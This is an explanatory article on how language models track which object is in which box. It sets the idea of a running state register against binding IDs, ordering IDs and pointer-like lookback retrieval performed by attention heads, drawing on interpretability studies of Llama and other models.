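# Binding identifiers and pointer-like retrieval in place of a state register in language models

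## What is a state register, and how could a model do without one?

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text. Given a few sentences about which object is in which box, such a model can often name the object in a particular box, even if the text has moved things around. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who study the internal computations of neural networks, try to find out how. The model could use a state register, as in ordinary computing, which is a fixed place that holds the current situation and that the model updates with each new sentence. Experiments on language models suggest that the model instead marks an object and its box with a shared binding ID, which it uses to search back through the text when asked a question.

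Asking whether a model "has a state" can mean asking whether some automaton (an abstract machine that steps from one state to the next) gives the same answers as the model, whether the model arrives at its answers the way that automaton does, or which kinds of change a search through the text could handle at all. These questions can have different answers.

### Two ways to keep track of boxes

Consider this short text, which stops just before the answer:

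> The apple is in Box 0, the peach is in Box 1, and the jar is in Box 2. Put the watch into Box 1. Move the apple from Box 0 to Box 2. Remove the peach from Box 1. Box 1 contains the

The correct next word is "watch". A reader could find it by writing down a table after the first sentence and updating the table after each later sentence.

| After the sentence | Box 0 | Box 1 | Box 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
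| The apple is in Box 0 ... | apple | peach | jar |
| Put the watch into Box 1 | apple | peach, watch | jar |
| Move the apple from Box 0 to Box 2 | empty | peach, watch | jar, apple |
| Remove the peach from Box 1 | empty | watch | jar, apple |

Once the table is up to date, this reader can discard the text and keep only the last row, which takes no more space for a long story than for a short one.

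Another reader draws no table. She keeps the text, waits for the question, and then finds the sentences that mention Box 1: the peach was there, the watch went in, the peach came out. She never works out what Box 2 holds, because nobody asked. In this method, called query-time retrieval, the text itself serves as the memory. It grows with every sentence, and the reader doesn't work out the whole situation before the question. Both readers answer every question of this kind correctly, so their correct answers don't reveal which method they used, but their mistakes might. An error in the table carries into every later entry that builds on it, whereas a reader who overlooks a sentence during one search may still answer the next question correctly.

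In *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) consider the same alternatives for language models. One hypothesis is that the model builds up the state of all the boxes as it processes the text from left to right, so it has a running state (a representation of the whole current situation) at each point. The other is that it gathers only the information relevant to the queried box, and only once the query has specified that box.

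The text above is a simplified version of a test from *Entity Tracking in Language Models* (Kim and Schuster, 2023). The full test uses seven boxes, each holding at most three objects drawn from a list of 100 nouns such as "book", "rock" and "brain". Each of the 2,200 scenarios starts with a description of the boxes, followed by 12 random but valid operations that put an object into a box, remove one, or move one between boxes. Each scenario has 91 test items, one for each box after the description and again after each operation. An answer counts as correct only if it names everything in the box and nothing else. Kim and Schuster deliberately left out instructions to empty a box, because a model could ignore everything before such an instruction.

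They also scored the results by how many operations had affected the box in question. Each operation affects at most two of the seven boxes, so many questions concern a box that nothing has happened to. *Code Pretraining Improves Entity Tracking Abilities of Language Models* (2024) points out that copying from the opening description is enough to answer those. Two of the models that Kim and Schuster prompted with worked examples, GPT-3 and Flan-T5, largely repeated the opening description whatever had happened since. A GPT-3.5 model did better, and after seven operations on a box it still gave the full contents in more than a quarter of cases. These models are old and their scores are little guide to how current ones perform, but the test is still in use.

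One variant of the task, which helps distinguish the two readers, adds an instruction to move the *contents* of one box to another without naming the objects. The reader with the table can follow this almost as easily as an instruction that names them. The reader who searches must first find out what the first box held at that moment. When Kim and Schuster trained a smaller model, T5, on the ordinary task, it became nearly perfect. With this instruction added, it got slightly worse, and almost all of its mistakes were on items that required the new instruction. This hints that T5 was searching, but accuracy figures alone cannot show how it worked internally.

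Kim and Schuster anticipated the objection that few people could keep seven boxes in mind. They replied that models of this type can look back at any earlier part of the text, so the fair comparison is with a person who may reread the description after hearing the question.

### The box world as a finite automaton

The reader with the table behaves like a finite automaton. Such a machine has a finite set of states $Q$, a finite set of inputs $\Sigma$, a start state $q_0$ and a transition function $\delta : Q \times \Sigma \to Q$, which gives the next state for each combination of present state and input. It begins in $q_0$ and then follows

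$$q_t = \delta(q_{t-1}, x_t)$$

for each input $x_t$ in turn. Textbooks usually add a set of accepting states, with which the machine says yes or no to a whole sequence. For boxes it is more useful to add an output function that takes a state and a box number and returns the contents of that box.

In the box world, a state $s$ assigns to every object either a box or "nowhere". Every object starts nowhere, and the opening description counts as a series of "put" instructions. Putting object $o$ into box $b$ sets $s(o) = b$, moving it to box $c$ sets $s(o) = c$, and removing it sets $s(o)$ to nowhere. All other objects stay where they are. Because $\delta$ must return a state for every combination of state and instruction, impossible instructions need a convention, for instance that removing a pear from a box without a pear changes nothing.

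The set of states is finite but enormous. There are 166,751 ways to fill one box with at most three of 100 objects, so the upper limit for seven boxes is a little under $10^{37}$ states. No network could store a separate entry for each state, but a register would need only one slot per box, or one per object, and a rule for changing the slots.

The reader who searches the text also gives exactly the same answers as this automaton. The existence of an automaton with the right behaviour is therefore a weak condition, and it doesn't show whether anything in the reader's head, or in a model, goes through the states $q_1, q_2, q_3$ in order.

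Recurrent neural networks, an older kind of language model, fit the automaton description naturally. Such a network reads a text one item at a time and carries forward a single vector, its hidden state. *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* (2017) writes this as a function that takes $h_t$ and the next input $x_{t+1}$ and returns $h_{t+1}$, which is the form of $\delta$ with vectors in place of a finite set of states. The early part of the text can affect later output only through $h$. Researchers have extracted explicit automata from such networks since the 1990s, and Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, treat that work as early mechanistic interpretability.

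The extraction methods divide the space of hidden vectors into regions, treat each region as a state and follow the network from region to region. Many of them rest on what *On Computability, Learnability and Extractability of Finite State Machines* (2020) calls the clustering hypothesis, that the hidden vectors of a trained network form clusters matching the states of the smallest automaton for the task. Sometimes two vectors in one region move to different regions on the same input, so the extracted machine has no single next state and the researcher has to divide the space differently. Extracting an automaton from a transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, is harder because a transformer has no single vector to carry forward.

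### What a transformer stores

A transformer splits its text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and computes a separate vector for each token position. It refines these vectors over a series of layers. The vector at one position, as it passes up through the layers, is the residual stream: each layer reads from it and adds to it. Leaving out some rescaling, Barez and colleagues write the vectors $h_\ell$ after layer $\ell$ as

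$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

where $h'_\ell$ stands for the sum of the first two terms. The MLP part (a small network of its own) works on each position in isolation. Attention is the only part that carries information from one position to another.

For attention, each layer computes three further vectors from the residual stream at every position: a query, a key and a value. In the informal gloss of *KV Cache Compression Through the Lens of Transform Coding* (2026), the query stands for the information a token needs, the key for what a token has to offer, and the value for what it contributes. The layer compares the query $q_t$ at position $t$ with the key $k_s$ at each position $s$ up to and including $t$, and adds up the values in proportion to the match:

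$$\text{output}_t = \sum_{s \le t} a_{ts}\, v_s, \qquad a_{ts} \propto \exp\!\left(q_t \cdot k_s / \sqrt{d}\right)$$

Here $d$ is the number of entries in each query and key vector, and the weights $a_{ts}$ add up to one. If the query at the last token matches the key at "watch" much better than any other key, the output is close to the value stored at "watch". Each layer runs several such comparisons in parallel, in units called attention heads.

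The restriction to $s \le t$ is the causal mask. Because of it, the vectors at "the peach is in Box 1" contain no information about the watch mentioned a sentence later, or about the question. Song, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Attention with Lookahead Keys*, list as one weakness of the standard design that when the question comes at the end of the text, the representations of earlier tokens cannot take it into account.

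A running model stores the keys and values of all earlier tokens in a key-value cache so that it doesn't have to recompute them. Each new token adds its own key and value in every layer, and the existing entries don't change. An ordinary transformer therefore can't rewrite entries in its cache the way the pencil-and-paper reader rewrites her table. Fixed entries are standard but not necessary, since Song and colleagues propose a variant that revises the keys of earlier tokens as the text unfolds.

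A model could still keep a running state without changing anything in place. At the end of each sentence, it could recompute the whole table and store it in the newest token's vectors, and later tokens could attend only to the latest copy. The architecture makes it easy to leave facts where they are and search for them later, but it allows both methods, and only experiments on trained models can show which one they use.

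### Probes and interchange interventions

The probe is the older of the two main research tools. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) describes how a researcher collects a trained model's internal vectors on many texts, then trains a separate classifier to predict some property of the text from them. In the boxes example, the property might be where the apple is. If the classifier predicts well on new texts, the vectors contain information about the apple's location.

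Belinkov's main worry is that researchers train the probe and the model separately, so a good probe score doesn't show whether the model uses the information the probe finds. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy, 2020) found that networks can encode information their task doesn't require. The study trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and gave some of them only past-tense sentence pairs, so that tense could not help. A probe on one of these networks still distinguished past from present with 82.8% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. When the same network was trained on mixed tenses, the probe's accuracy was 82.9%. Much of the tense information came from pretrained word vectors. In networks that started from random word vectors, accuracy fell to a little over 60%.

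A probe can also do well because its test is too easy. In 2021 Li and colleagues reported that a probe could recover the state of about three quarters of the items in texts about, among other things, beakers of coloured liquid that someone pours and drains. Kim and Schuster re-examined the beaker results and found that in 62.7% of cases the beaker was still in its opening state. In many others it was empty, which can be inferred from a single "drain" instruction. The probe scored 86.8% on these trivial cases together, but only 3.1% on the remaining 12.4%, where a correct answer required following a change.

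Researchers have to change something inside a model to find out what it uses. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) defines an interchange intervention as running the model on two inputs, a base and a source, then repeating the base run with one internal state replaced by its counterpart from the source run. The replaced state can be a whole vector or, as *Causal Abstraction* (2023) describes, a variable spread over several components.

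Suppose the base text puts the apple in Box 0 and the peach in Box 1, and the source text swaps them. The researcher copies the vectors at the closing full stop from source to base, in every layer, and then asks what Box 0 contains. The model should now answer "peach" if the full stop holds a table that is read at later tokens, but still "apple" if the model retrieves the answer from the tokens that name the objects. An answer of "apple" would not rule out a table, since the table might be stored at some other token. Barez and colleagues also warn against reading too much into a positive result, because transformers often hold the same information in several places, and a part with a strong effect on the output may be only a small piece of the mechanism.

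### What a true register would predict

If a model kept a register, a probe on one fixed-size set of activations should be able to recover the contents of every box at the end of any sentence, before anyone asks a question. Tang and colleagues suggest the last token's residual stream as one such set. With query-time retrieval, only the contents of the queried box need to appear there, and only after the text has named that box. The test means little unless the probe is simple, because a powerful probe with access to all the tokens could do the searching itself. The beaker results show why the probe must also succeed on boxes whose contents have changed.

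A single edit to the register should carry over to every later answer. Suppose a researcher alters the stored state at the end of the example text so that the apple is in Box 1 instead of Box 2. The model should now list the apple under Box 1 and not Box 2, and if the text then moves the apple out of Box 1, the model's answers should reflect that move. If only the answer about Box 1 changes, the researcher has probably changed how the model produces that answer without changing the register. Passing this test is weaker evidence of a register when the text mentions the apple only once, because a model that searches its notes would also change all its answers if the researcher altered its only note. The test is more informative after several sentences about the apple, when a searching model would have several notes but a register would still have one entry.

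Finally, the next state should depend only on the present state and the next input. If two texts $u$ and $v$ lead to the same state, then adding the same sentence $x$ to both must lead to the same state again:

$$q(u) = q(v) \;\Rightarrow\; q(ux) = q(vx) \quad \text{for every } x$$

The example text ends with the watch in Box 1 and the jar and the apple in Box 2. Another text could state this in one sentence without mentioning a peach. A model with a register would store the same state after either text, so it should handle "Put the peach into Box 0" equally well after both. A model that searches the earlier text still has the sentence about removing the peach in its cache, and that sentence may interfere with the new instruction. No real network will treat two different texts exactly alike, and length alone can affect accuracy, so a fair comparison uses texts of similar length and looks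 for errors that depend on what happened earlier to a particular object.

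## How does a model mark which attribute belongs to which entity?

A text about one person and one country leaves no doubt about who lives where. Once it mentions two people and two countries, a model needs some way to tell which country goes with which person. Psychologists know this as the binding problem, and Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How Do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, studied how language models solve it. Their main task uses texts like this one:

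> Alice lives in the capital of France. Bob lives in the capital of Thailand.

Suppose a text says that Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob lives in the capital of Thailand. If a model is asked which city Bob lives in, it should answer "Bangkok". The model can learn in training that Bangkok is the capital of Thailand, but only the text connects Bob with Thailand, so that connection must be in the activations the model computes from the text. Feng and Steinhardt proposed that the model labels "Alice" and "France" with one binding ID and "Bob" and "Thailand" with another, and that it answers a question about Bob by retrieving the country with Bob's ID.

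### The binding functions

Feng and Steinhardt number the entity-attribute pairs in a text $k = 0, 1, 2, \dots$ and use binding functions to describe the activations at each item, meaning the token's residual-stream vectors at all layers. $\Gamma_E(e, k)$ gives the activations at entity $e$ when it belongs to pair $k$, and $\Gamma_A(a, k)$ does the same for attribute $a$.

The key claim of the hypothesis is that $\Gamma_A$ depends on the country and the number of the pair, but not on the person. The activations at "France" would therefore contain "France" and "pair 0", and nothing about Alice that affects later answers. The name and the country would be linked only by their shared pair number.

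### Transplanting and moving items

One prediction concerns interchange interventions on a single item. Suppose a second text begins with Carol, who lives in the capital city of Peru. A researcher copies the activations at "Peru" into the first text, replacing those at "France", and leaves the activations at all other tokens unchanged. The model would find no match for Alice if the copied activations marked Peru as Carol's country, but it should place Alice in Lima if they marked Peru only as the country of pair 0.

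Feng and Steinhardt ran such transplants on LLaMA-30b, and the results fitted the second description. After they replaced the first attribute, the model gave the new attribute high probability when asked about the first entity, and its answer about the second entity stayed the same. After they replaced both items of the first pair, the model matched the new entity with the new attribute. When asked about the entity they had removed, it gave roughly equal probability to every candidate. They call this property factorizability because each item's activations can be exchanged separately.

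Matching by ID also predicts position independence, meaning that the model's answers should not depend on where the items appear in the text. The models in this study use rotary position embeddings, which apply a token's position when a layer compares queries with keys rather than adding it to the residual stream. A researcher can therefore keep the activations at "Alice" fixed and change only the position used when later tokens attend to them. Feng and Steinhardt gradually shifted the positions of the two entities until they had swapped, then did the same with the two attributes. If position carried the binding, the answers would have switched, but they hardly changed for the entities and changed only a little for the attributes.

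The small change was that an attribute moved to a later position became a more likely answer, whichever entity the question named. Feng and Steinhardt treat this as a bias, since rotary embeddings tend to weaken attention to distant tokens. The model answered correctly again when they subtracted each attribute's typical score or gave all attributes the same position. Neither correction uses the true pairs, so the information about them must have come from the activations.

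### Swapping two IDs

Transplants replace everything at a token, the word as well as its ID. To change the ID alone, Feng and Steinhardt assumed that the binding functions are sums:

$$\Gamma_E(e,k) = f_E(e) + b_E(k), \qquad \Gamma_A(a,k) = f_A(a) + b_A(k)$$

Here $f$ is a vector for the word and $b$ is a vector for the ID. Each ID $k$ has one vector for entities, $b_E(k)$, and another for attributes, $b_A(k)$. Alice and France share the number $k$, but the vectors representing it at the two tokens may differ.

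Nobody can observe $b_A(0)$ or $b_A(1)$ directly, but their difference is easy to estimate. Averaged over many texts, the activations at the second attribute minus those at the first give

$$\Delta_A(1) = b_A(1) - b_A(0)$$

because the words themselves average out. Adding this difference to the activations at "France" should turn its ID from 0 into 1:

$$f_A(\text{France}) + b_A(0) + \Delta_A(1) = f_A(\text{France}) + b_A(1)$$

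Subtracting it from the activations at "Thailand" turns that ID from 1 into 0. Alice still has ID 0, which now matches Thailand, so the model should place her in Bangkok and Bob in Paris. Swapping only the IDs of Alice and Bob should have the same effect. With both swaps, Alice and France both have ID 1, so the original answers should return.

| IDs swapped | Alice | Bob | France | Thailand | Predicted city for Alice | Accuracy on the original pairing (first entity, second entity) |
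|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | Paris | 0.99, 1.00 |
| Countries | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | Bangkok | 0.00, 0.03 |
| People | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | Bangkok | 0.00, 0.01 |
| Both | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | Paris | 0.97, 0.99 |

The last column gives the results for LLaMA-30b, with the differences estimated from 500 samples. The double-swap row is the most informative because if the first edit had lowered accuracy merely by damaging the activations, a second edit of the same kind would hardly restore it. Random vectors of the same length had almost no effect, and accuracy stayed at 0.97 or above.

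Swapping IDs also changes answers that require a further reasoning step. In a harder version of the task, the text says only that Elizabeth lives in the capital of France. The question then adds statements such as "The person living in Paris likes tan" and asks which colour Elizabeth likes. The larger LLaMA-65b correctly answered 73% of questions about the first person and 79% about the second. Swapping one side's IDs reduced accuracy to between 24% and 28%, and swapping both sides' IDs restored it to 71% and 77%.

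Feng and Steinhardt also tested sentences with three terms, such as "Carol from Italy likes arts", and the swaps worked almost perfectly. But each test kept one of the three terms constant, so the model still had only pairs to distinguish.

### Distance between IDs, and transfer between tasks

Feng and Steinhardt tested which vectors could work as IDs. They first gave both entity-attribute pairs in a text the same ID, which reduced accuracy to chance. They then added a new vector to each pair and checked whether the model could tell the pairs apart again. The new vectors were mixtures of two differences, $\Delta(1)$ and $\Delta(2)$, which they had measured in texts with three pairs. Accuracy stayed close to 50% when the two new vectors were near each other, but it was consistently high when they were far apart, even for mixtures well outside the range of the original IDs.

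The IDs therefore seem to lie in a continuous subspace, where distance determines how well the model can separate two pairs. Feng and Steinhardt speculated that certain attention heads compare IDs, because the match between a query and a key could measure this distance. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) later found a signal for order in the space where queries and keys interact. This signal usually takes up only two or three dimensions, while a separate signal for word identity takes up nine or ten.

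IDs also work outside the task they come from. For texts about three people and their countries, Feng and Steinhardt replaced the differences between the IDs with differences they had measured on another task.

| Source of the ID differences | Form of the source text | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Same task | Alice lives in the capital city of France. | 0.88 |
| Parallel lists | Alice and Bob live in the capital cities of France and Thailand respectively. | 0.87 |
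| Fruits | Alice likes eating the apple. | 0.80 |
| Shapes | The square is green. | 0.71 |
| Biographies | About Alice: (a sentence about her work) | 0.47 |
| No difference added | | 0.30 |
| Random directions | | 0.31 |

Guessing would give 0.33. The parallel lists show that a name and a country need not be in the same clause to get matching IDs, which counts against the idea that the ID merely marks a clause. Results are much worse for the biographies, where the attribute is a whole sentence. Feng and Steinhardt did not expect an edit designed for one-token attributes to work there. The table is good evidence that different tasks share IDs when the items are single words, but it provides little evidence about longer descriptions.

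The swaps worked better in larger models of both families they tested, LLaMA and Pythia. They concluded that binding IDs appear in every sufficiently large model of these families, and that larger models' representations may be easier to interpret. Size may not be the only factor, since later studies have found related signals in much smaller, newer models.

### Direct binding

Feng and Steinhardt also report a task on which the scheme fails. The model has to classify a film review as positive or negative by giving a letter, and the list of options comes before the review:

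> C: Negative
> A: Positive

LLaMA-30b couldn't do the task in this unusual order, so the experiment used tulu-13b, a model with further training on instructions. The source text swapped the letters, so that A meant negative and C meant positive. The experiment then copied activations from the source text into the original, starting from the end of each line.

Transplanting the activations at just the final fragment of the option word and the white space after it reversed the answers almost completely. Both texts have the same words at those tokens, and "Negative" comes first in both, so under the binding ID hypothesis its ID should also be the same and the transplant should have had no effect. The activations at the end of "Negative" must therefore contain the letter itself. Feng and Steinhardt call this direct binding, because the model stores an item's partner with it instead of giving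 both items the same ID. They showed it for one task and one model, which rules out binding IDs as a universal method but doesn't show how common direct binding is.

### Ordering IDs

The number $k$ in the binding functions is a pair's position in the sequence of pairs. Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models*, asked whether the model represents that order explicitly. They used texts that list seven objects and the boxes that hold them. In one example, Boxes Z, M, H, L, T, E and F hold coffee, a stone, a map, a coat, a string, a watch and meat, in that order, and the text ends with "Box Z contains the".

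From 1,000 texts, they collected the activations at the box's letter in the question, such as the "Z" in that last phrase. They then applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a set of vectors varies most. In the middle layers of Llama2-7B, the boxes lined up along one direction in the order they were mentioned, whatever their letters. They call this signal an ordering ID.

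To test whether the model uses this direction, Dai and colleagues moved the activations at "Z" along it in equal steps. Without any change, the model answered "coffee". One step produced "stone" and two steps produced "map". Three steps produced "map" again, although "coat" was next in line, and four, five and six steps produced "string", "watch" and "meat". Dai and colleagues attribute the repetition to the signal being continuous. Each place in the order covers a range of values, so a step of fixed size can stay within a range or jump over one. This fits the earlier finding that nearby IDs are hard to tell apart. On average, an item's score peaked at about the number of steps that matched its place in the list. They found the same pattern in Llama3-8B, Qwen1.5 and Pythia.

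Dai and colleagues then wrote texts in which the objects and boxes were unrelated, such as "I see apple, somewhere else there is Box E". The direction still tracked the order almost as well. The ordering ID is therefore mainly a count, which the model keeps even when there is nothing to bind. In a text that pairs each object with one box, the first object and the first box get the same count, so the count can serve as their binding ID.

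Feng and Steinhardt edited the items in the text, but Dai and colleagues edited only the question. Dai and colleagues inferred from the answers that their edit had changed the binding ID, and they acknowledge that they did not directly observe the connection between the two kinds of ID.

### Order of mention without token position

Feng and Steinhardt found that binding doesn't depend on token position, and Dai and colleagues found that it depends on order of mention. These results are compatible because an entity's token position can change while its order of mention stays the same. For example, putting "There is no particular reason" before the text about boxes moves every box several tokens to the right, but Box M is still the second box.

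Dai and colleagues tested whether the order direction encodes order of mention or token position. When they varied the length of the opening phrase, the direction correlated strongly with order of mention and hardly at all with phrase length. In another test, they inserted a long run of interjections ("ah, ah, ...") after the first pair. A step along the direction still led to the second object, whereas it would have led to an interjection if the step meant "move two tokens to the right".

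Feng and Steinhardt's position test also intervenes at a late stage. They let the model compute the activations at "Alice" and "Bob" normally, and changed the apparent positions only after the model had written "first" and "second" into those activations. The test shows that these markers, once assigned, work without the original positions. Both studies leave open how the model assigns the markers.

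### Later results

The models in these two studies are old, and the texts contain only two to seven pairs. *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) found ordering IDs in larger and newer models, including Llama-3.1-405B, which use them in a form of retrieval called a lookback. However, *Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) found that in lists of 20 groups, the order signal becomes blurred in the middle, where models also rely on other signals.

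*The Geometry of Contextual Relations* (Zhou, 2026) reports the most direct recent test of whether models count names or statements. In "Alice and Bob eat the apple. Carol eats the pear", Carol is the third person but belongs to the second statement. Zhou examined activations in Qwen, Gemma and Llama models at the last token of questions about people like Carol. In at least 96% of cases, they were closer to the typical activations for the second statement than to those for the third, so the count in the question follows statements rather than names.

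Zhou also measured how the activations at the end of a question change when the question moves from one fact to another, and averaged the change over many texts. Adding this average change to a question in a new text with four facts made Qwen answer with the intended fact in 84.1% of cases, Gemma in 53.9% and Llama in 36.2%. Adding random directions almost never did. The order signal thus carries over to new names and contents, but much less reliably in some models. In lists of up to eight facts, the vectors for later facts lay closer together, and it was harder to steer models towards facts with close neighbours. This may help explain the blurring that Gur-Arieh and colleagues observed, since models confuse nearby IDs.

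Zhou found the effect in models from 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. In OLMo-2-7B, which has public copies from different stages of training, the activations after a question at first depended on the person it named. By 42 billion tokens of training, they depended on the order of the facts instead, when the model still answered only about half of the questions correctly.

One number per pair isn't enough when a text gives several facts about each person. In *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models*, Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2026) used texts in which Sean hails from Phoenix and lives in Perm, while Jose was born in Austin and lives in Berlin. They could read two numbers from the activation at the token "Berlin", one marking Jose as the second person and the other marking "lives in" as the second relation. The activations at the city tokens formed a grid when plotted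 along two directions. When the researchers moved an attribute's activation across this plane, its score as an answer was highest in its own cell of the grid and fell towards the edges.

The second number reflects the relation a fact expresses as well as the order of the words that follow a name. When the researchers changed the order of the facts about later people, each fact largely kept the number its relation had in the first person's description. Relations with similar meanings also had similar positions in the grid.

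This study also qualifies the idea that all tasks share a single set of IDs. A projection fitted to texts on one subject often recovered the numbers poorly from texts on another, and did better after the researchers added a translation vector to the activations. They calculated that vector separately for each cell of the grid, so part of the improvement is automatic. Still, Zhou's description of the question's activations also includes an offset specific to each text. Such an offset would cancel out when one ID is subtracted from another, which may be why Feng and Steinhardt could transfer differences between IDs from one task to another so easily.

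### Where the memory is

In the transplant experiments, Feng and Steinhardt kept all other activations fixed, including those at the full stops and any later words. A completed table stored at one of those tokens would still have paired Alice with France, so the changed answer must have come from the country's own token. This is evidence against a state register, at least for short texts that describe a situation that doesn't change.

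The memory consists of tags, one for each item. In the text about seven boxes, the seven objects and seven boxes would have fourteen tags, each stored in the key-value cache with its item. No single tag records what is in Box M, so finding its contents requires comparing its tag with the tags of the objects. Changing who lives where requires edits at two separate tokens, as in the swap of France and Thailand, because there is no central entry to correct.

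Prakash and colleagues found that a token can hold other tokens' ordering IDs as well as its own. In stories where two characters each fill a container with a drink, the token for each drink held copies of the IDs of its character and container. Each drink token therefore holds something like one row of a table.

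## How does the model follow the mark to the answer?

To use a mark, the model has to find it again. When a text ends with "Box F contains the", something at the last token has to direct attention to one of the objects mentioned earlier. Researchers first identified the attention heads that do this, and later worked out what kind of information passes between them.

### Four groups of attention heads

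Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, traced these heads in Llama-7B. Their texts describe seven boxes whose contents never change. One begins "The apple is in Box F", lists six more boxes and ends with "Box F contains the". The description names the object before the box, but the question names the box first, so the model can't answer by finding an earlier phrase that matches the question and copying the next word.

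To find the relevant heads, the researchers ran the model on a text and replaced one head's contribution to another with its contribution on a text with different objects, letters and question. If the probability of the right answer fell sharply, the connection between the two heads mattered. The researchers started with the heads that affect the answer directly, then worked backwards to the heads that affect those, and so on. After they dropped heads that contributed less than 1%, 72 remained in four groups.

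| Group | Token where it acts | Attends mainly to | Passes on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structure readers (5) | the earlier "F" | the words of its own clause | something the position detectors use |
| Position detectors (20) | the "F" in the question | the earlier "F" | the position of the apple |
| Position transmitters (7) | the last token | the "F" in the question | the position of the apple |
| Value fetchers (40) | the last token | "apple" | the word "apple" |

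Some heads appear in more than one group because they act at more than one token. One head in layer 11 belongs to three groups.

The first three groups in the table bring the apple's position to the last token. The value fetchers use this position only in their query, where it determines which token they attend to. They then copy the word from the apple's own token into the answer.

The evidence that a position travels along this route comes from copying the heads' outputs from the model's run on one text into its run on another. In a shortened example, the original text puts a document in Box X, a pot in Box Y and a cross in Box Z, and asks about Box X. A second text has a book, a cup and a computer in Boxes A, B and C, and asks about Box C. Copying a group of heads' output from the second run into the first should make the model answer "computer" if the group carries the object itself,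 or "cross", the third object in the original text, if it carries a position. A similar test checked whether the heads carried the box's letter. All the value fetchers carried the object, while 14 of the 20 position detectors and five of the seven position transmitters carried its position. The structure readers fitted none of the three descriptions, and Prakash and colleagues named them for their attention pattern alone.

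When every other head's output was replaced with its average, the 72-head circuit still answered 66% of questions correctly, the same as the whole model. Guessing would give 14%, and random sets of 72 heads got almost nothing right. But the circuit doesn't fully explain how the whole model answers. Disabling the value fetchers reduced the circuit's accuracy to zero but the whole model's only to 19%, so other heads may partly replace them. Disabling the structure readers reduced the whole model's accuracy only to 58%.

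The same 72 heads also recovered 88% to 97% of the accuracy of three fine-tuned versions of Llama-7B. Two of these, trained on arithmetic, answered the box questions more accurately than the original model. Transplanting the outputs of their value fetchers into the original model raised its accuracy to their level. The extra training seems to have improved an existing procedure without replacing it.

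It was less clear what "position" meant. In further transplants, the position led to the expected object in 35% of cases when the second text started with filler words, but in only 25% when it started with an extra object and box. Changing a statement to "is *not* in" reduced the figure to 18%. Prakash and colleagues guessed that the model counts pairs of objects and boxes from the start of the text and registers how each pair is related. This fits the ordering IDs that Dai and colleagues described in the same year. But 35% is low, so position was probably not the only thing guiding the search.

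Llama-7B is an old model that got a third of these simple questions wrong, and the exact list of attention heads found in it is now mainly of historical interest. The idea that the last token receives a position before it receives the object has lasted longer.

### Addresses, pointers and payloads

In their later work on beliefs, Prakash and colleagues generalized this idea as the lookback. The model copies one piece of information, the source reference, to two tokens. One copy, the address, sits at the earlier token beside the payload, which is the information to be retrieved. The other copy, the pointer, sits at the later token, where the model needs the payload.

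A cloakroom works in a similar way. The attendant pins one half of a numbered ticket to a coat and gives the other half to the owner. The number contains no information about the coat, but anyone who presents the matching half can get the coat back.

An attention head does the matching. Suppose the residual stream at the earlier token contains an address $a$ and a payload $c$, and the residual stream at the later token contains a pointer $p$. Ignoring everything else in the two vectors, the head computes

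$$\text{match} = (W_Q\, p) \cdot (W_K\, a), \qquad \text{retrieved} = W_O W_V\, c$$

where the four $W$ matrices are fixed by training. The first expression is the usual comparison of query and key, and the second is what the head brings back. The pointer and the address need not be identical. They only have to give a large product after $W_Q$ and $W_K$ have transformed them.

The lookback resembles an older finding, the induction head, which finds an earlier occurrence of the current word and copies the word that followed it. An induction head depends on a word being repeated in the text, but in a lookback the model places both matching copies, and they can represent something other than a word, such as "first character".

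Prakash and colleagues also suggest why training might produce lookbacks. A model processes a story before it reaches the question, and working out the answer to every possible question would be wasteful. It can instead store addresses alongside information that may be useful later, then construct a pointer once it reaches the question.

### Two lookbacks in one story

One of their stories about characters and drinks reads, in simplified form:

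> Bob fills a bottle with beer. Carla fills a cup with coffee. What does Bob believe the bottle contains?

The full version adds that the containers are opaque and tells the model to answer "unknown" if a character has no belief about a container. Most of the 15 models they tried did poorly, especially the smaller ones. They analysed three that scored above 80%: Llama-3-70B-Instruct, Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. The layer numbers below are for the 70B model.

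In layers 20 to 34, the tokens "Bob" and "bottle" hold ordering IDs that mark them as the first character and the first object. By layers 33 to 38, the token "beer" holds copies of both IDs, along with its own ID marking it as the first drink.

When the question mentions Bob and the bottle again, their IDs move to those words and then, by layer 34, to the last token. There they form a pointer that matches the address at "beer". The payload of this first retrieval, the binding lookback, is the ID "first drink", not the word "beer".

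The last token holds this ID from layer 34 to layer 52, then uses it as the pointer for another retrieval, the answer lookback. Between layers 52 and 56, attention finds the token marked "first drink" and retrieves the word itself.

| | Binding lookback | Answer lookback |
|---|---|---|
| Address at "beer" | first character, first object | first drink |
| Pointer at the last token | first character, first object | first drink |
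| Payload | the ID "first drink" | the word "beer" |

If the question is what Bob believes about the *cup*, the pointer combines "first character" with "second object" and matches neither drink. The right answer is "unknown". When the researchers changed the character's ID in such a question to match the container's owner, the model named a drink instead. The algorithm they describe covers only questions with a match and doesn't explain how a failed match produces the word "unknown". An attention head always distributes its full weight over some tokens, so a failed match doesn't automatically give an empty result.

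### Testing the lookbacks

The main tests are interchange interventions on 80 pairs of stories. The model answered all of these stories correctly, so the results describe how it succeeds but don't explain why it sometimes fails.

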